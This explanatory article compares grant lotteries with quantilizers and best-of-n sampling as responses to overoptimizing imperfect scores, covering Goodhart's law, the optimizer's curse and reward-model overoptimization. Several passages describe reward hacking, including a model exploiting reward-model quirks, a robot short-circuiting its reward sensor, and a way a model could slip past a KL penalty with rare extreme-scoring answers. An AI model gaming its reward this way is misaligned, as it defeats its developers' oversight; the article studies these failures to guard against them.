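# Choosing at random among good-enough options to avoid overoptimizing an imperfect score

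## Why would anyone choose at random among good options?

When the only way to rank options is an imperfect score, a chooser can use the score to find the options that look good enough, then choose among them at random. Research funders in New Zealand, Switzerland and Germany have awarded some grants this way. Some AI researchers have proposed the same procedure as a safeguard for systems that pick their outputs or actions by a score. They reason that the very highest score is sometimes a sign that the score has gone wrong. The arguments for these two uses differ, and evidence for one argument can easily be mistaken for evidence for the other.

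### A grant panel and a language model

Suppose a panel of scientists has forty strong proposals and money for ten awards. Several reviewers mark each proposal, and the panel funds the ten with the highest average marks. The rank at which the money runs out is the funding line. The panel wants to fund good research, but nobody can yet measure the quality of research that hasn't been done. The tenth and eleventh proposals may differ by a tenth of a point, and one reviewer being in a better mood could have reversed their order.

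Suppose someone asks a language model to explain a blood test result. The system draws sixteen answers from the model, a second model scores each one, and the user sees only the answer with the top score. This is called best-of-n sampling, where n is the number of answers drawn. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used values of n as high as 60,000. The second model is a reward model. Developers train it on judgements, usually by people, about which of two answers is better, so that it can stand in for those people. Developers can also use the reward model in reinforcement learning, where they adjust the language model step by step until it produces high-scoring answers without having to select from several samples.

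In both examples, the true objective is what the chooser wants (good research, a helpful answer) but can't measure when choosing. The proxy is the measurable score used instead. A proxy can predict well and still measure something else. In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) describe a case in which researchers searched medical records for predictors of stroke and found accidental injury, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies among the strongest. The records showed who had seen a doctor and received a stroke diagnosis, so the predictors largely identified people who use a lot of health care.

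Overoptimization means selecting so hard on the proxy that the true objective gets worse while the proxy keeps rising. It is the worst case of a more general problem, Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In the early 1970s, several central banks tried to control inflation by targeting monetary measures that had reliably tracked it. Thomas and Uminsky recount that in most cases the relationship broke down once the measure became the target.

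That wording leaves open how much damage to expect. Mathematical versions came only in recent years, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives one that distinguishes a weak form, in which optimizing the measure further doesn't improve the true objective, from a strong form, in which it harms that objective. Overoptimization is the strong form. Someone facing only the weak form wastes effort by selecting harder but has no reason to fear the top-scoring option.

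### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, sort the failures into four kinds by what causes them.

Regressional failure comes from noise. If the score is the true value plus random error, an option with a very high score probably got it partly by luck. A coach who drafts basketball players on height alone will get better players than average, though not as good as one would expect from their height. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this kind of failure as unavoidable, since every inexact measure has some error.

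Extremal failure happens when selection reaches a range where the usual relationship between the proxy and the true objective no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge that is accurate in ordinary weather may read too low in a storm beyond its design limits, so its readings stop tracking wind damage when the damage is greatest.

In causal failure, someone raises the proxy by means other than improving the true objective. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of umbrellas and rain, which go together even though carrying an umbrella does not make it rain.

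Adversarial failure requires other people or agents with their own goals. After England's health service set targets for emergency waiting times in the 2000s, some hospitals kept patients queuing in ambulances. Officially, 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they had been.

The kinds often occur together, and the same symptom can have more than one cause. Gao and colleagues apply the scheme to reward models, using the length of a chatbot's answers as an example. Longer answers may be better across the range that the reward model saw in training but only ramble past that range, which would be extremal failure. Or informative answers may tend to be long, so the reward model learns to score length itself and selection produces length without information, which would be causal failure. In related experiments, they did see models give very long answers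 where people would have preferred a short one. They expected no adversarial failure in their own results because the models, of the GPT-3 generation, could not deliberately manipulate the reward model. That judgement was about the models of 2022, and they warned that their findings might not hold for more capable ones.

According to Demski and Garrabrant, these failures appear in a rough order as selection gets stronger, with regressional first, then causal, then extremal, then adversarial. If they are right, a proxy can pass every check under mild selection and then fail with little warning under stronger selection.

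The case for random choice depends most on whether the score fails through noise or in some other way. If noise is the only problem, then under simple assumptions about its distribution, the top-scoring option is still the best bet, even though it will turn out worse than its score suggests. Extremal failure is the clearest case in which it can help to pass over the top scorer. The benefit is harder to predict when people game the score. If applicants have learned what reviewers like to read, polished but weak proposals may fill the whole upper band, and a draw within that band will mostly pick those.

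### From satisficing to random choice

The idea of stopping at "good enough" predates its use against overoptimization. Herbert Simon, an economist who studied how organisations make decisions, proposed it for a different purpose in 1955. His paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* gives the example of a person selling a house who considers any offer above $15,000 satisfactory and any offer below it unsatisfactory. Simon gives more than one reason why this division can make sense, even though a rational seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000. Offers may come one at a time, so that the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Or extra money may matter so little beyond a certain point that the division is a fair approximation of what the seller cares about.

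Both answers depend on how hard it is to find the best option. Simon estimated that there are about 10<sup>24</sup> legal ways to play sixteen moves, eight by each player, from the middle of a chess game. He could cut the number of lines to examine to fewer than a hundred by looking only for clearly winning positions and stopping once he found a way to force one.

*Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon's Nobel lecture (1978), gives the general rule. The decision maker forms an aspiration about how good an option to expect, searches, and takes the first option that meets it. Simon called this satisficing, and a satisficer accepts any option whose score passes a set threshold. With experience, the aspiration rises where good options are plentiful and falls where they are scarce.

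Simon proposed satisficing because knowledge and computation are limited, not because a score might be misleading. If anything, Simon favored proxies, and the lecture lists replacing abstract goals with tangible, measurable subgoals as one way to make a hard decision manageable. Simon knew that subgoals could be chosen badly. In Milwaukee in the 1930s, Simon had watched two agencies that jointly ran the city's playgrounds quarrel over money, because one saw a playground as a green space to maintain and the other saw it as a place for children to play under supervision. Satisficing does not correct a wrong subgoal, because a satisficer still pursues that subgoal until the result is good enough.

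Simon's rule also doesn't include a random draw. But if options turn up in random order, as samples from a language model do, taking the first acceptable one is the same as drawing at random from all the acceptable ones. This is no longer true if the chooser controls the order of search. That could matter for a capable AI system, because a satisficer is free to pass its threshold by any means, including extreme ones such as building a maximizer, a system that pursues the highest score without limit. This objection appears in *New paper* (2015), where the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, announced a more exact rule proposed by its researcher Jessica Taylor.

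Taylor's rule needs a base distribution, which is the ordinary range of options and their probabilities before the proxy is used to select among them. For an AI system, it might be the actions a person would be likely to take, each weighted by how likely it is. A quantilizer ranks the options by the proxy and draws at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to the base distribution. MIRI reports that when q is one tenth, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times that of drawing from the base distribution with no selection. An option that is very rare in the base distribution therefore stays unlikely, however high its score.

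Funders use a similar method called a partial lottery, in which reviewers screen proposals and a draw then decides some or all of the awards. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) describes a design that funds the top group outright, rejects the bottom group and gives every proposal in the middle an equal chance. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes a simpler design, used by the British Academy and others, that enters every proposal above a single threshold into the draw.

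### Three separate claims

People who favour random choice among good options tend to make three claims together. They need separate evidence, so each gets a name.

One reason to choose at random is that small score differences near the top carry little information about the true objective. Funders usually start from this argument. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2022) describes the random draw as an addition to peer review, for use when peer review can no longer distinguish between most of the remaining applications. Reviewers might be very good at separating forty strong proposals from two hundred weak ones and still have nothing useful to add about the order of the forty.

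Choosing at random among the top options gives up little, provided the draw includes only options that the score can't distinguish. If ranks six to fifteen are indistinguishable, a draw among them loses nothing on average. If the funder widens the draw to all forty, and the top five really were better than the bottom five, it loses something. The loss therefore depends on where the funder sets the threshold, and evidence that a draw within one band loses little doesn't show that a wider draw would too.

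One argument for choosing at random is that it guards against bad choices. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a heap of apples. If the heap is large and only one apple is rotten, a random pick is very likely safe, but someone who searches as hard as possible using a faulty standard might end up choosing from only the bad ones.

The information claim and the cost claim do not imply the protection claim. If the scores among the panel's top twenty proposals are pure noise, drawing ten of them at random gives the same expected quality as funding the ten with the highest scores. A random draw improves the average result only if the highest-scoring options tend to be worse than those just below them. The score must therefore still carry information near the top, but higher scores there must predict lower quality.

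Choosing at random can also protect against errors in the score while lowering the quality of most answers. Suppose a system samples 1,000 answers, and one of them gets the highest score by exploiting a quirk in the reward model. Best-of-n returns that answer every time, while a random draw from the top hundred returns it one time in a hundred. But if the reward model ranks the other ninety-nine correctly, then on almost every question the user gets an answer noticeably worse than the best of them. The protection also weakens as more answers in the pool exploit the quirk. If sixty of the top hundred did, the draw would return one of them 60% of the time.

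A chooser seldom knows which of these situations is the real one. That is the best argument for treating random choice as a precaution that is worth a small loss, even if the top option usually turns out to be fine. Whether the loss is small and whether random choice protects against a bad outcome still have to be established separately.

Funders mostly have other reasons for drawing lots. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* reports that many agencies have cited saving reviewers' time, and that advocates also say a draw makes decisions near the funding line less arbitrary, encourages high-risk research and limits the effect of reviewers' partiality. The argument about time relies only on the information and cost claims. The arguments about partiality and high-risk research come closer to the protection claim, since partiality and aversion to risk are systematic errors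 that could put the wrong proposals on top, but a draw can correct only the errors made inside the pool. NERC (2025), the UK's environmental research funder, examined whether a scheme that used partial randomisation reduced bias against disabled, ethnic-minority and female applicants. It found some evidence of less bias than in earlier schemes, but the difference was small and depended heavily on the outcome of that particular draw. NERC had expected a small effect, because a draw cannot undo bias from the earlier step, when the panel sorts applications into bands.

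## If a score is merely noisy, why not take the top option?

Noise alone gives a chooser no reason to avoid the top-scoring option, however unreliable the score, if the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, have the same spread for every option and are unrelated to the options' true values. Noise does change how much value the chooser should expect from that option and how much they should expect to lose by taking a different one.

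### What noise does to the top score

Write each option's score as its true value plus an error that averages zero. Reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences, is then

reliability = variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors).

Suppose a proposal scores ten points above the average. How far above the average should the panel expect its true value to be? If true values and errors both follow normal distributions, the best guess lies on a straight line, whose slope is the covariance of score and true value divided by the variance of the scores. Because the errors are unrelated to the true values, that covariance is simply the variance of the true values, and the slope is the reliability:

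expected true value = average + reliability × (score − average).

At a reliability of 0.3, the proposal's ten-point lead becomes an expected lead of three points. Statisticians call this shrinkage. It pulls every score towards the average by the same proportion, so the order of the scores doesn't change.

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect the result to fall short of that estimate, even when none of the estimates is biased. An option gets to the top partly by luck, so its estimate is usually too high. With three equally good options and errors with a standard deviation of one, the top estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. With thirty options, it is too high by about two, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

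The curse weakens as the real differences between options grow. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation and found that when the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the chooser finds the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 (the original paper had 0.22). At three standard deviations apart, the chooser finds the best option 98% of the time and overestimates by 0.07. Disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good and it doesn't matter which one is chosen, so it is a poor guide to whether the choice was a mistake. The statistician Andrew Gelman similarly argues in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the fault lies in the optimistic forecast, not the decision.

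Shrinkage can correct the forecast, but it relies on assumptions about how the true values are distributed. Mudd and colleagues (2025) study online experiments that use the same data to pick a winner and to measure its effect. They propose shrinking each experiment's estimate by its own factor, which makes the result less sensitive to those assumptions.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe best-of-n sampling as subject to the winner's curse, the auction term for the same effect. The curse explains why the chosen answer's score overstates its quality, but doesn't by itself explain why quality would fall as n grows. For quality to fall, the score must have some other fault.

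### A hundred noisy options

Some arithmetic shows what a random draw costs. Take a hundred options and let the standard deviation of their true values be the unit. On average, the highest of a hundred normally distributed scores lies 2.51 standard deviations of the score above the mean, and the ten highest average about 1.73. Scores are more spread out than true values, by a factor of 1/√reliability, because they include the errors. Shrinkage then multiplies by the reliability, which leaves

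- top option: √reliability × 2.51
- random pick from the top ten: √reliability × 1.73.

At a reliability of 0.3, the top option has an expected true value of about 1.37, and the random pick about 0.95. The top option's expected true value is far below its score, which is about 4.6 in the same units, but no other way of choosing from these scores has a higher expected true value. At a reliability of 0.05, the expected true values are about 0.56 for the top option and 0.39 for the random pick.

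The random pick keeps about 69% of the gain from selection in both cases. The gain is smaller when reliability is low, so the loss from drawing at random falls from about 0.43 to about 0.17. Low reliability therefore reduces the loss from a draw but doesn't make a draw better than taking the top option. A loss of 0.17 may well be worth accepting if the draw saves a long committee meeting, but then the reason for the draw is the time saved.

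A funder in this position would gain more by improving the score than by changing the selection rule. Raising the score's reliability from 0.05 to 0.3 increases the expected value of the top option from 0.56 to 1.37. If reviewers' errors are independent, this requires about eight reviewers instead of one.

### Unequal noise

Real scores are not all equally noisy, and adjusting for the differences can change the ranking. Suppose proposals' true values average 6 with a standard deviation of 1, and a single reviewer's error has a standard deviation of 2. Two reviewers give one proposal an average of 9, and eight reviewers give another an average of 8.5. The first score has a reliability of one third and shrinks to 7.0. The second has a reliability of two thirds and shrinks to about 7.7, so the funder should prefer the second proposal.

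Gu and Koenker (2023), in *Invidious Comparisons*, study this general problem of picking the best group from measurements of unequal precision. A list ordered by raw score will have too many poorly measured options at the top. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate according to its reliability and rank by the results. The chooser can then take the top option from this corrected ranking, so the argument against taking the highest raw score is not an argument for lotteries, although people sometimes present it as one.

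Goldberg, Fanti and Shah prove a much more general result in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, which is that if a funder knows the joint probability distribution of true quality and review scores, some deterministic choice is always at least as good as any lottery. Once the scores are in, each possible ranking of the proposals has an expected utility, and since there are finitely many rankings, at least one has the highest. A lottery picks among rankings with certain probabilities, so its expected utility is a weighted average of theirs and can't exceed the highest.

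The proof doesn't require normal distributions, equal noise or independent errors. It holds for any funder whose goal depends only on the ranking chosen and the true quality of the proposals, whether that goal is to catch the single best proposal or to achieve a high average.

The result is awkward for the Swiss National Science Foundation, which uses a fully specified statistical model to decide which proposals enter its draw. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah point out that a deterministic choice under the same model would do at least as well in expectation. They simulated reviews in which some reviewers were stricter than others. The Swiss draw, their own lottery rule and a deterministic choice based on adjusted scores performed similarly. Choosing by raw average was much worse, so correcting for strict reviewers mattered far more than whether the final step was random.

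### When extreme scores mean very little

A very high score is weaker evidence of a good option if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an extreme error falls off more slowly than any exponential curve. Such a score then more often comes from one enormous error on an option that may be quite ordinary, whereas with normally distributed errors it usually comes from a good option whose score was also raised by error.

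*When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) shows this in a simulation of fifty firms. Each firm has an equal chance of having high skill (worth 1) or low skill (worth 0), and its performance is its skill plus a fixed amount of luck. In every period, new firms replace the worst-performing tenth. When luck follows a normal distribution, the share of high-skill firms keeps rising. When luck follows a very heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with one degree of freedom), the share rises at first and then falls back towards 50%. In the heavy-tailed case, firms that have survived a hundred periods are less likely to have high skill than firms that have survived twenty.

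When luck follows the heavy-tailed distribution, a firm with a performance of 1.6 has about a 72% chance of having high skill. At a performance of 10 the chance is 55%, and at 100 it is barely above one half. If luck were normally distributed, a performance of 10 would make high skill almost certain.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold for acceptance rises, the average true value of the options above it eventually falls back to the average of all the options. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, that average grows without bound. El-Mhamdi and Hoang likewise trace the difference between useless and harmful optimization to the tail of the error. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously*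 (2025), as the error's tail gets heavier relative to that of the true objective, further selection first stops helping and then lowers the expected result.

Here a random draw can beat the top scorer. Among a hundred firms from Denrell and colleagues' heavy-tailed model, the top performer has high skill about 52% of the time, and a random pick from the top ten about 58%. However, the benefit comes from accepting less extreme scores. Kwa and colleagues note that their threshold model could also describe a satisficer who picks at random among acceptable actions. If the threshold is high enough, the satisficer's picks are no better than average, even though it chooses at random.

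Independent error can also do only limited damage. A better option always has at least as good a chance of passing a threshold as a worse one, so the options that pass are, on average, no worse than the full set, though selecting them may be wasted effort.

Heavy tails can also defeat a common safeguard in AI training. Developers often penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. Kwa and colleagues show how a model could get around this penalty. It behaves normally almost all the time, but with a small probability c/t it produces an answer whose score exceeds some huge number t. This raises its average score by about c. As t grows, such answers become so rare that the penalty approaches zero, while the model is no more useful than before.

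Kwa and colleagues looked for signs of heavy-tailed errors in two open reward models, the larger with about seven billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 answers from a chat model looked roughly normally distributed. When the team searched for text that this model would score extremely highly, the highest score they found was about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary answers. This is decent evidence against heavy tails in those models, though the team could search only a tiny part of the possible text and measured the scores rather than the errors in them. They also warn that later reward signals may behave differently.

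Heavy-tailed errors seem even less plausible for grant panels, because reviewers mark on a scale with a maximum, which limits the size of any error. A developer can cap a reward in the same way, but this has a drawback if the true objective has a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system, where a capped reward gives the system no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses.

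Repeated measurement can help too. When Denrell and colleagues redrew each firm's luck every period, the share of high-skill firms kept rising even with heavy tails, because a firm could no longer get through every round on one stroke of luck.

### When the error depends on the option

Even errors without a heavy tail can cause trouble if they are larger for some kinds of option than for others. Such differences seem likely for both reviewers and reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect they are why Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization even though reward models appear to have thin tails.

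In one example with ordinary noise, true values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one. Options within one standard deviation of the average have scoring errors with a standard deviation of two, and the others have none. A panel might score this way if it agreed about the outstanding and hopeless proposals but disagreed wildly about the rest. The score is unbiased at every level of quality, yet most of the very highest scores belong to middling options with large positive errors.

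When this model generates a hundred options, the top scorer has an expected true value of only about 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for a random pick from the top ten. The random pick is therefore better on average, even without a heavy tail or anyone gaming the score.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* analyses a worse case, in which the largest errors tend to fall on the options with the lowest true value. Harder selection then drives the true value of the chosen option towards zero, well below that of the average option. This happens faster when the error has a thinner tail, the reverse of what one would expect from the case where errors are independent of true value. One therefore has to know which options get extreme errors, as well as how often those errors occur.

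Even so, a chooser who knew how the errors were distributed wouldn't choose at random. In the heavy-tailed model of firms, such a chooser would take the firm whose performance is nearest to 1.6 and get high skill about 72% of the time instead of 58%. In the example with the divided panel, the best choice is the option scoring nearest to 1.7, with an expected true value of about 0.9 against 0.5 for the random draw. Both choices are deterministic, as the proof by Goldberg and colleagues implies they can be. The random draw beats the top scorer in these examples only because it sometimes picks the lower-scoring options that an informed chooser would pick deliberately.

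### What is left for a random draw to do

The best remaining argument for choosing at random is that nobody knows how the score's errors are distributed. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah think this is normal in peer review. Statistical models of reviewers have done poorly in practice, funders rarely have a record of true quality to check a model against, and a point on a review scale may not correspond to a fixed amount of value. Writing about charitable funding in *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), Chris Smith similarly argues that Bayesian corrections, including shrinkage, are often unrealistic when the uncertainty is poorly understood, and that it is a mistake to express all uncertainty as precise probabilities.

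Not knowing how noisy a score is matters less than it may seem to when the noise is equal and independent across options. A funder who doesn't know whether the reliability is 0.1 or 0.5 would rank the options the same way in both cases. The uncertainty affects the choice only when different assumptions about the error would put different options on top.

The argument for a lottery requires both an error that the chooser can't put probabilities on and a decision to guard against the worst case. Suppose a funder has two proposals and money for one, and can't say which is better or even how likely each is to be better. If the funder simply picks one, the worst case is that the other was better, and the chance of having funded the better one is then zero. A coin toss makes that chance one half whichever is better, so a funder who wants to do as well as possible in the worst case should toss the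 coin. But a funder who considers the two equally likely to be better has no reason to prefer the coin to picking either one. It is also reasonable to accept that the probabilities are unknown and still not choose to guard against the worst case.

The proof holds the review data fixed and counts only the quality of what the funder selects, so it doesn't cover the other reasons for a draw. If a slightly higher score can no longer secure a grant, applicants may spend less time polishing their applications, and Goldberg and colleagues cite work suggesting that a lottery can curb this kind of waste. They also note that a lottery could have the opposite effect, because cautious applicants might prepare more and reviewers might find new ways to influence the odds. A funder may also think it fair to give applicants the same chance when the panel can't tell them apart, and would then have a reason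 to use a draw whatever its effect on average quality.

A draw can also help a funder learn what effect its grants have. If a panel always funds the top ten proposals, it never sees what the tenth would have achieved without the money, or the eleventh with it. When chance decides between similar proposals, the funder can estimate that effect by comparing how the winners and losers later do. That estimate may be worth a small loss in the quality of this year's awards, especially to a funder who expects to run the same competition for decades.

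## What does choosing at random from the top options guarantee?

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of its base distribution, however badly the proxy ranks the options. This bound holds without any assumption about how the proxy's errors are distributed, which the chooser usually doesn't know. But it limits harm only relative to the base distribution, and it doesn't guarantee that the quantilizer will do any good.

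### The bound and its proof

To apply Jessica Taylor's rule, you list the options from the highest proxy score to the lowest and add up their base probabilities in that order until the total reaches q. If an option would take the total past q, you keep only the part of its probability needed to reach q. You then discard everything below that point and divide the probabilities you kept by q so that they add up to one.

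Write b(x) for the probability of option x under the base distribution and p(x) for its probability under the quantilizer. An option wholly above the cut has p(x) = b(x)/q, the option at the cut has at most that much, and an option below the cut has zero. So for every option,

p(x) ≤ b(x)/q.

Now let h(x) be the harm that option x does, which can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by h(x) and adding up over all the options gives

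expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution.

The proof doesn't use the proxy scores, so the bound holds even if someone rigs the proxy to put the most harmful options first. If ordinary behaviour causes a disaster once in a million choices, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in ten thousand. But the bound is useless if ordinary behaviour causes a disaster once in a hundred choices, because the same quantilizer might then cause one every time.

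### In what sense is it the best rule?

Suppose a designer wants to keep expected harm within 1/q times the base level but knows nothing about which options are harmful. The rule must then satisfy p(x) ≤ b(x)/q for every option x. If it made one option twenty times as likely as the base distribution does, and all the harm came from that option, expected harm would be twenty times the base level. If the rule sometimes picks an option that never occurs in the base distribution, expected harm has no bound, because that option could be arbitrarily harmful without affecting the base average.

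Among the rules that give each option x a probability of at most b(x)/q, the quantilizer has the highest average proxy score. It does this by giving the top-scoring option its maximum probability, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. Taylor proved these results, and *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates and extends them.

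Taylor's result is a worst-case guarantee for a chooser who knows only that the base distribution is fairly safe on average. It therefore doesn't conflict with the proof by Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, which assumes the chooser knows the joint distribution of scores and true values.

Many training methods instead maximize a weighted sum of the proxy score and closeness to human behaviour. Carey points out that this can still result in always choosing a single action. When actions vary continuously, each one has a base probability of zero, so the possible loss is unlimited. The KL penalty has a related weakness because it limits only an average over the options. Kwa and colleagues showed that a model can therefore make a very rare answer vastly more likely while barely increasing the penalty. A quantilizer prevents this by separately limiting how much more likely each option can become.

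### An example with three answers

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example in which a language model can give three answers to a prompt. The proxy is 60% true value and 40% a spurious feature that the training data happened to reward.

| Answer | Base probability | True value | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
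| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Sampling from the base distribution, which amounts to imitating it, gives an average true value of 0.743. Gans uses the example to show how reinforcement learning can go wrong. As training optimizes the proxy more strongly, nearly all the probability moves to answer C, and the true value falls to 0.4.

A quantilizer with q = 0.5 takes the top half of the base distribution as ranked by the proxy. That half contains all of answer C's probability, 0.02, and 0.48 from answer A. Dividing by 0.5 gives C a probability of 4% and A 96%, so the average true value is 0.04 × 0.4 + 0.96 × 0.9 = 0.88.

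| Rule | Chance of answer C | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation (q = 1) | 2% | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.02 | 100% | 0.40 |
| Best-of-2 | 4% | 0.81 |
| Best-of-10 | 18% | 0.81 |
| Maximizer | 100% | 0.40 |

The quantilizer does well here because the bad answer is rare and the proxy ranks the other two correctly. If the base probabilities were 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, the quantilizer with q = 0.5 would choose C 60% of the time, and its average true value would be 0.60, compared with 0.645 for imitation. Even with the original numbers, the quantilizer has a lower average true value than imitation for any q below about 0.064.

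### Best-of-n has the same bound

Best-of-n can return an option only if that option appears among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times the option's base probability. Best-of-n therefore has the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. This limit is of little use at n = 60,000, which Gao and colleagues reached, because it allows harm up to 60,000 times the base level.

For the same limit, however, best-of-n achieves a lower average proxy score than a quantilizer. If each option's score is expressed as a percentile of the base distribution, between 0 and 1, and there are no ties, the highest of n random draws has an average percentile of n/(n+1). A quantilizer with q = 1/n draws evenly from the percentiles between 1 − 1/n and 1, so its average is 1 − 1/(2n). With n = 10, the averages are 0.909 for best-of-n and 0.95 for the quantilizer. Best-of-n averages lower because there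 is a 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%, chance that none of the ten draws is in the top tenth, in which case it returns an option from below the top tenth.

A program can't list every possible answer, so a practical quantilizer has to work from samples too. It can draw N answers and pick one at random from the k with the highest scores. Each answer drawn has at most a 1/k chance of being picked, so no option becomes more than N/k times as likely as it would be in a single draw. Picking from the top two of twenty has the same limit as best-of-10 and gives an average percentile of 0.929. Picking from the top hundred of a thousand raises the average to about 0.95 but needs a hundred times as many samples as best-of-10.

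Whether a higher percentile helps depends on the proxy. In the three-answer example, best-of-10 slightly outperforms the quantilizer with the same limit because it returns the bad answer a little less often. Experiments with learned reward models are needed to measure how often this happens in practice.

### Agents whose reward is sometimes wrong

A different guarantee holds if the designer can put an upper limit on how many options have a false score. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) considers an agent that moves among a finite number of states, each with a true reward between 0 and 1. The agent observes the true reward in most states, but in at most a fraction f of all states the observed reward is corrupt and the true reward may be zero. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward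 sensor and produces the maximum reading.

The quantilizing agent first visits every state. It then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least some threshold d, goes there and stays. Its regret is how much less true reward it gets per step than an agent that knew everything from the start.

The bound takes a few lines to derive. They assume that good states are plentiful, so that at least a share 1 − d of all states pass the threshold. At most a share f of all states are corrupt, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most f/(1 − d). Otherwise the agent gets at least d. Its expected reward is therefore at least

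d × (1 − f/(1 − d)).

This is highest when d = 1 − √f, where it equals (1 − √f)². Since no agent can get more than 1 per step, regret is at most 1 − (1 − √f)². This bound is about 0.06 if one state in a thousand is corrupt. Under the same conditions, an agent that maximizes observed reward can have a regret close to 1. The bound weakens quickly as corruption spreads, reaching 0.36 when 4% of states are corrupt.

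The guarantee assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other and stay in any state it chooses. Everitt and colleagues say that agents usually can't stay put outside toy problems. They also prove a bound for a more general agent that doesn't need to be able to stay put, but they describe that agent as purely theoretical because it has to estimate the value of every possible fixed policy.

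They tested the simpler idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing, while one, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9 each. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile and never averaged more than about 0.03 in true reward. With the theoretically recommended threshold, the quantilizing agent averaged 0.77 with four goal tiles, 0.50 with two and 0.05 with one. An even draw between the corrupt tile and the single goal tile would average 0.45, so the program evidently wasn't drawing evenly with one goal tile. A lower threshold raised the average in that case to 0.38.

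The individual results behind these averages were mostly very good or very poor, because each run tended to end up either on a good tile or on the bad one. That spread may be fine across a thousand small decisions, but it is much more worrying for one large decision that nobody can reverse.

Everitt and colleagues explain why randomness helps by comparing it to shuffling a list before sorting it. Shuffling guards against a list that someone may have arranged to make sorting as slow as possible, but it does nothing useful if the list is already in random order. Similarly, choosing a state at random would not help if states were corrupted at random. It helps because the corrupt states tend to be the ones a maximizer prefers.

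The result also depends on what the agent randomizes over. In one example, a single action leads to a good state, and many other actions lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. Softmax, a common method that picks actions at random but favours those with higher expected reward, nearly always ends up in the corrupt state. Choosing at random between the two states, with equal probability, leads to the corrupt one only half the time. Quantilizing over actions with equal base probabilities would have the same problem as softmax.

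### When is it better to imitate or to maximize?

Taylor's bound assumes that an option can be worse than its proxy score but never better. Carey drops this assumption, splits true value into the proxy score and a hidden part, and assumes that the hidden part averages at least −k under the base distribution. The best choice then depends on how extreme the hidden part can be.

- If the hidden part can be very bad but only moderately good, a quantilizer has the best guarantee.
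- If it can be very good but only moderately bad, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing or imitating, depending on the numbers. Maximizing is tolerable because its worst possible loss is limited.
- If it can be extreme in both directions, only imitation has any guarantee.

The third result may seem surprising, since a quantilizer stays fairly close to the base distribution. Suppose that people sometimes take an action with a hidden benefit of 1,000 and equally often take one with a hidden cost of 1,000. Imitating people preserves both actions, so the benefit and cost cancel out on average. But if the proxy ranks the costly action high and the beneficial one low, the quantilizer keeps only the costly one.

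It is hard to say in general which case a real task fits. A trading system that doesn't account for the risk of crashing the market fits the first case, because its profit figure leaves out a large cost but no comparable benefit. Open-ended work such as scientific research looks more like the third.

Carey also tested quantilizers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball video game, using recordings of people playing. In one control task, the goal was for a one-legged robot to hop forwards, but the proxy measured how far it leaned, so the system trained to maximize the proxy leaned over and fell. Quantilizers beat the maximizer in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, and only with q = 0.01. In the other two tasks, they did somewhat worse than imitation.

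Only the pinball game met the conditions of Taylor's theorem, so in theory quantilizers should have done best there. They may have done poorly because they had too little data. Carey had 380 recorded pinball games, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 had about four to learn from, compared with about 38 in the hopping task. The trained networks also only approximated the distribution that the theorem describes. The experiment was small, with five training runs per setting, but it suggests that imitation is harder to beat than maximizing in practice.

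### Why a threshold alone is not enough

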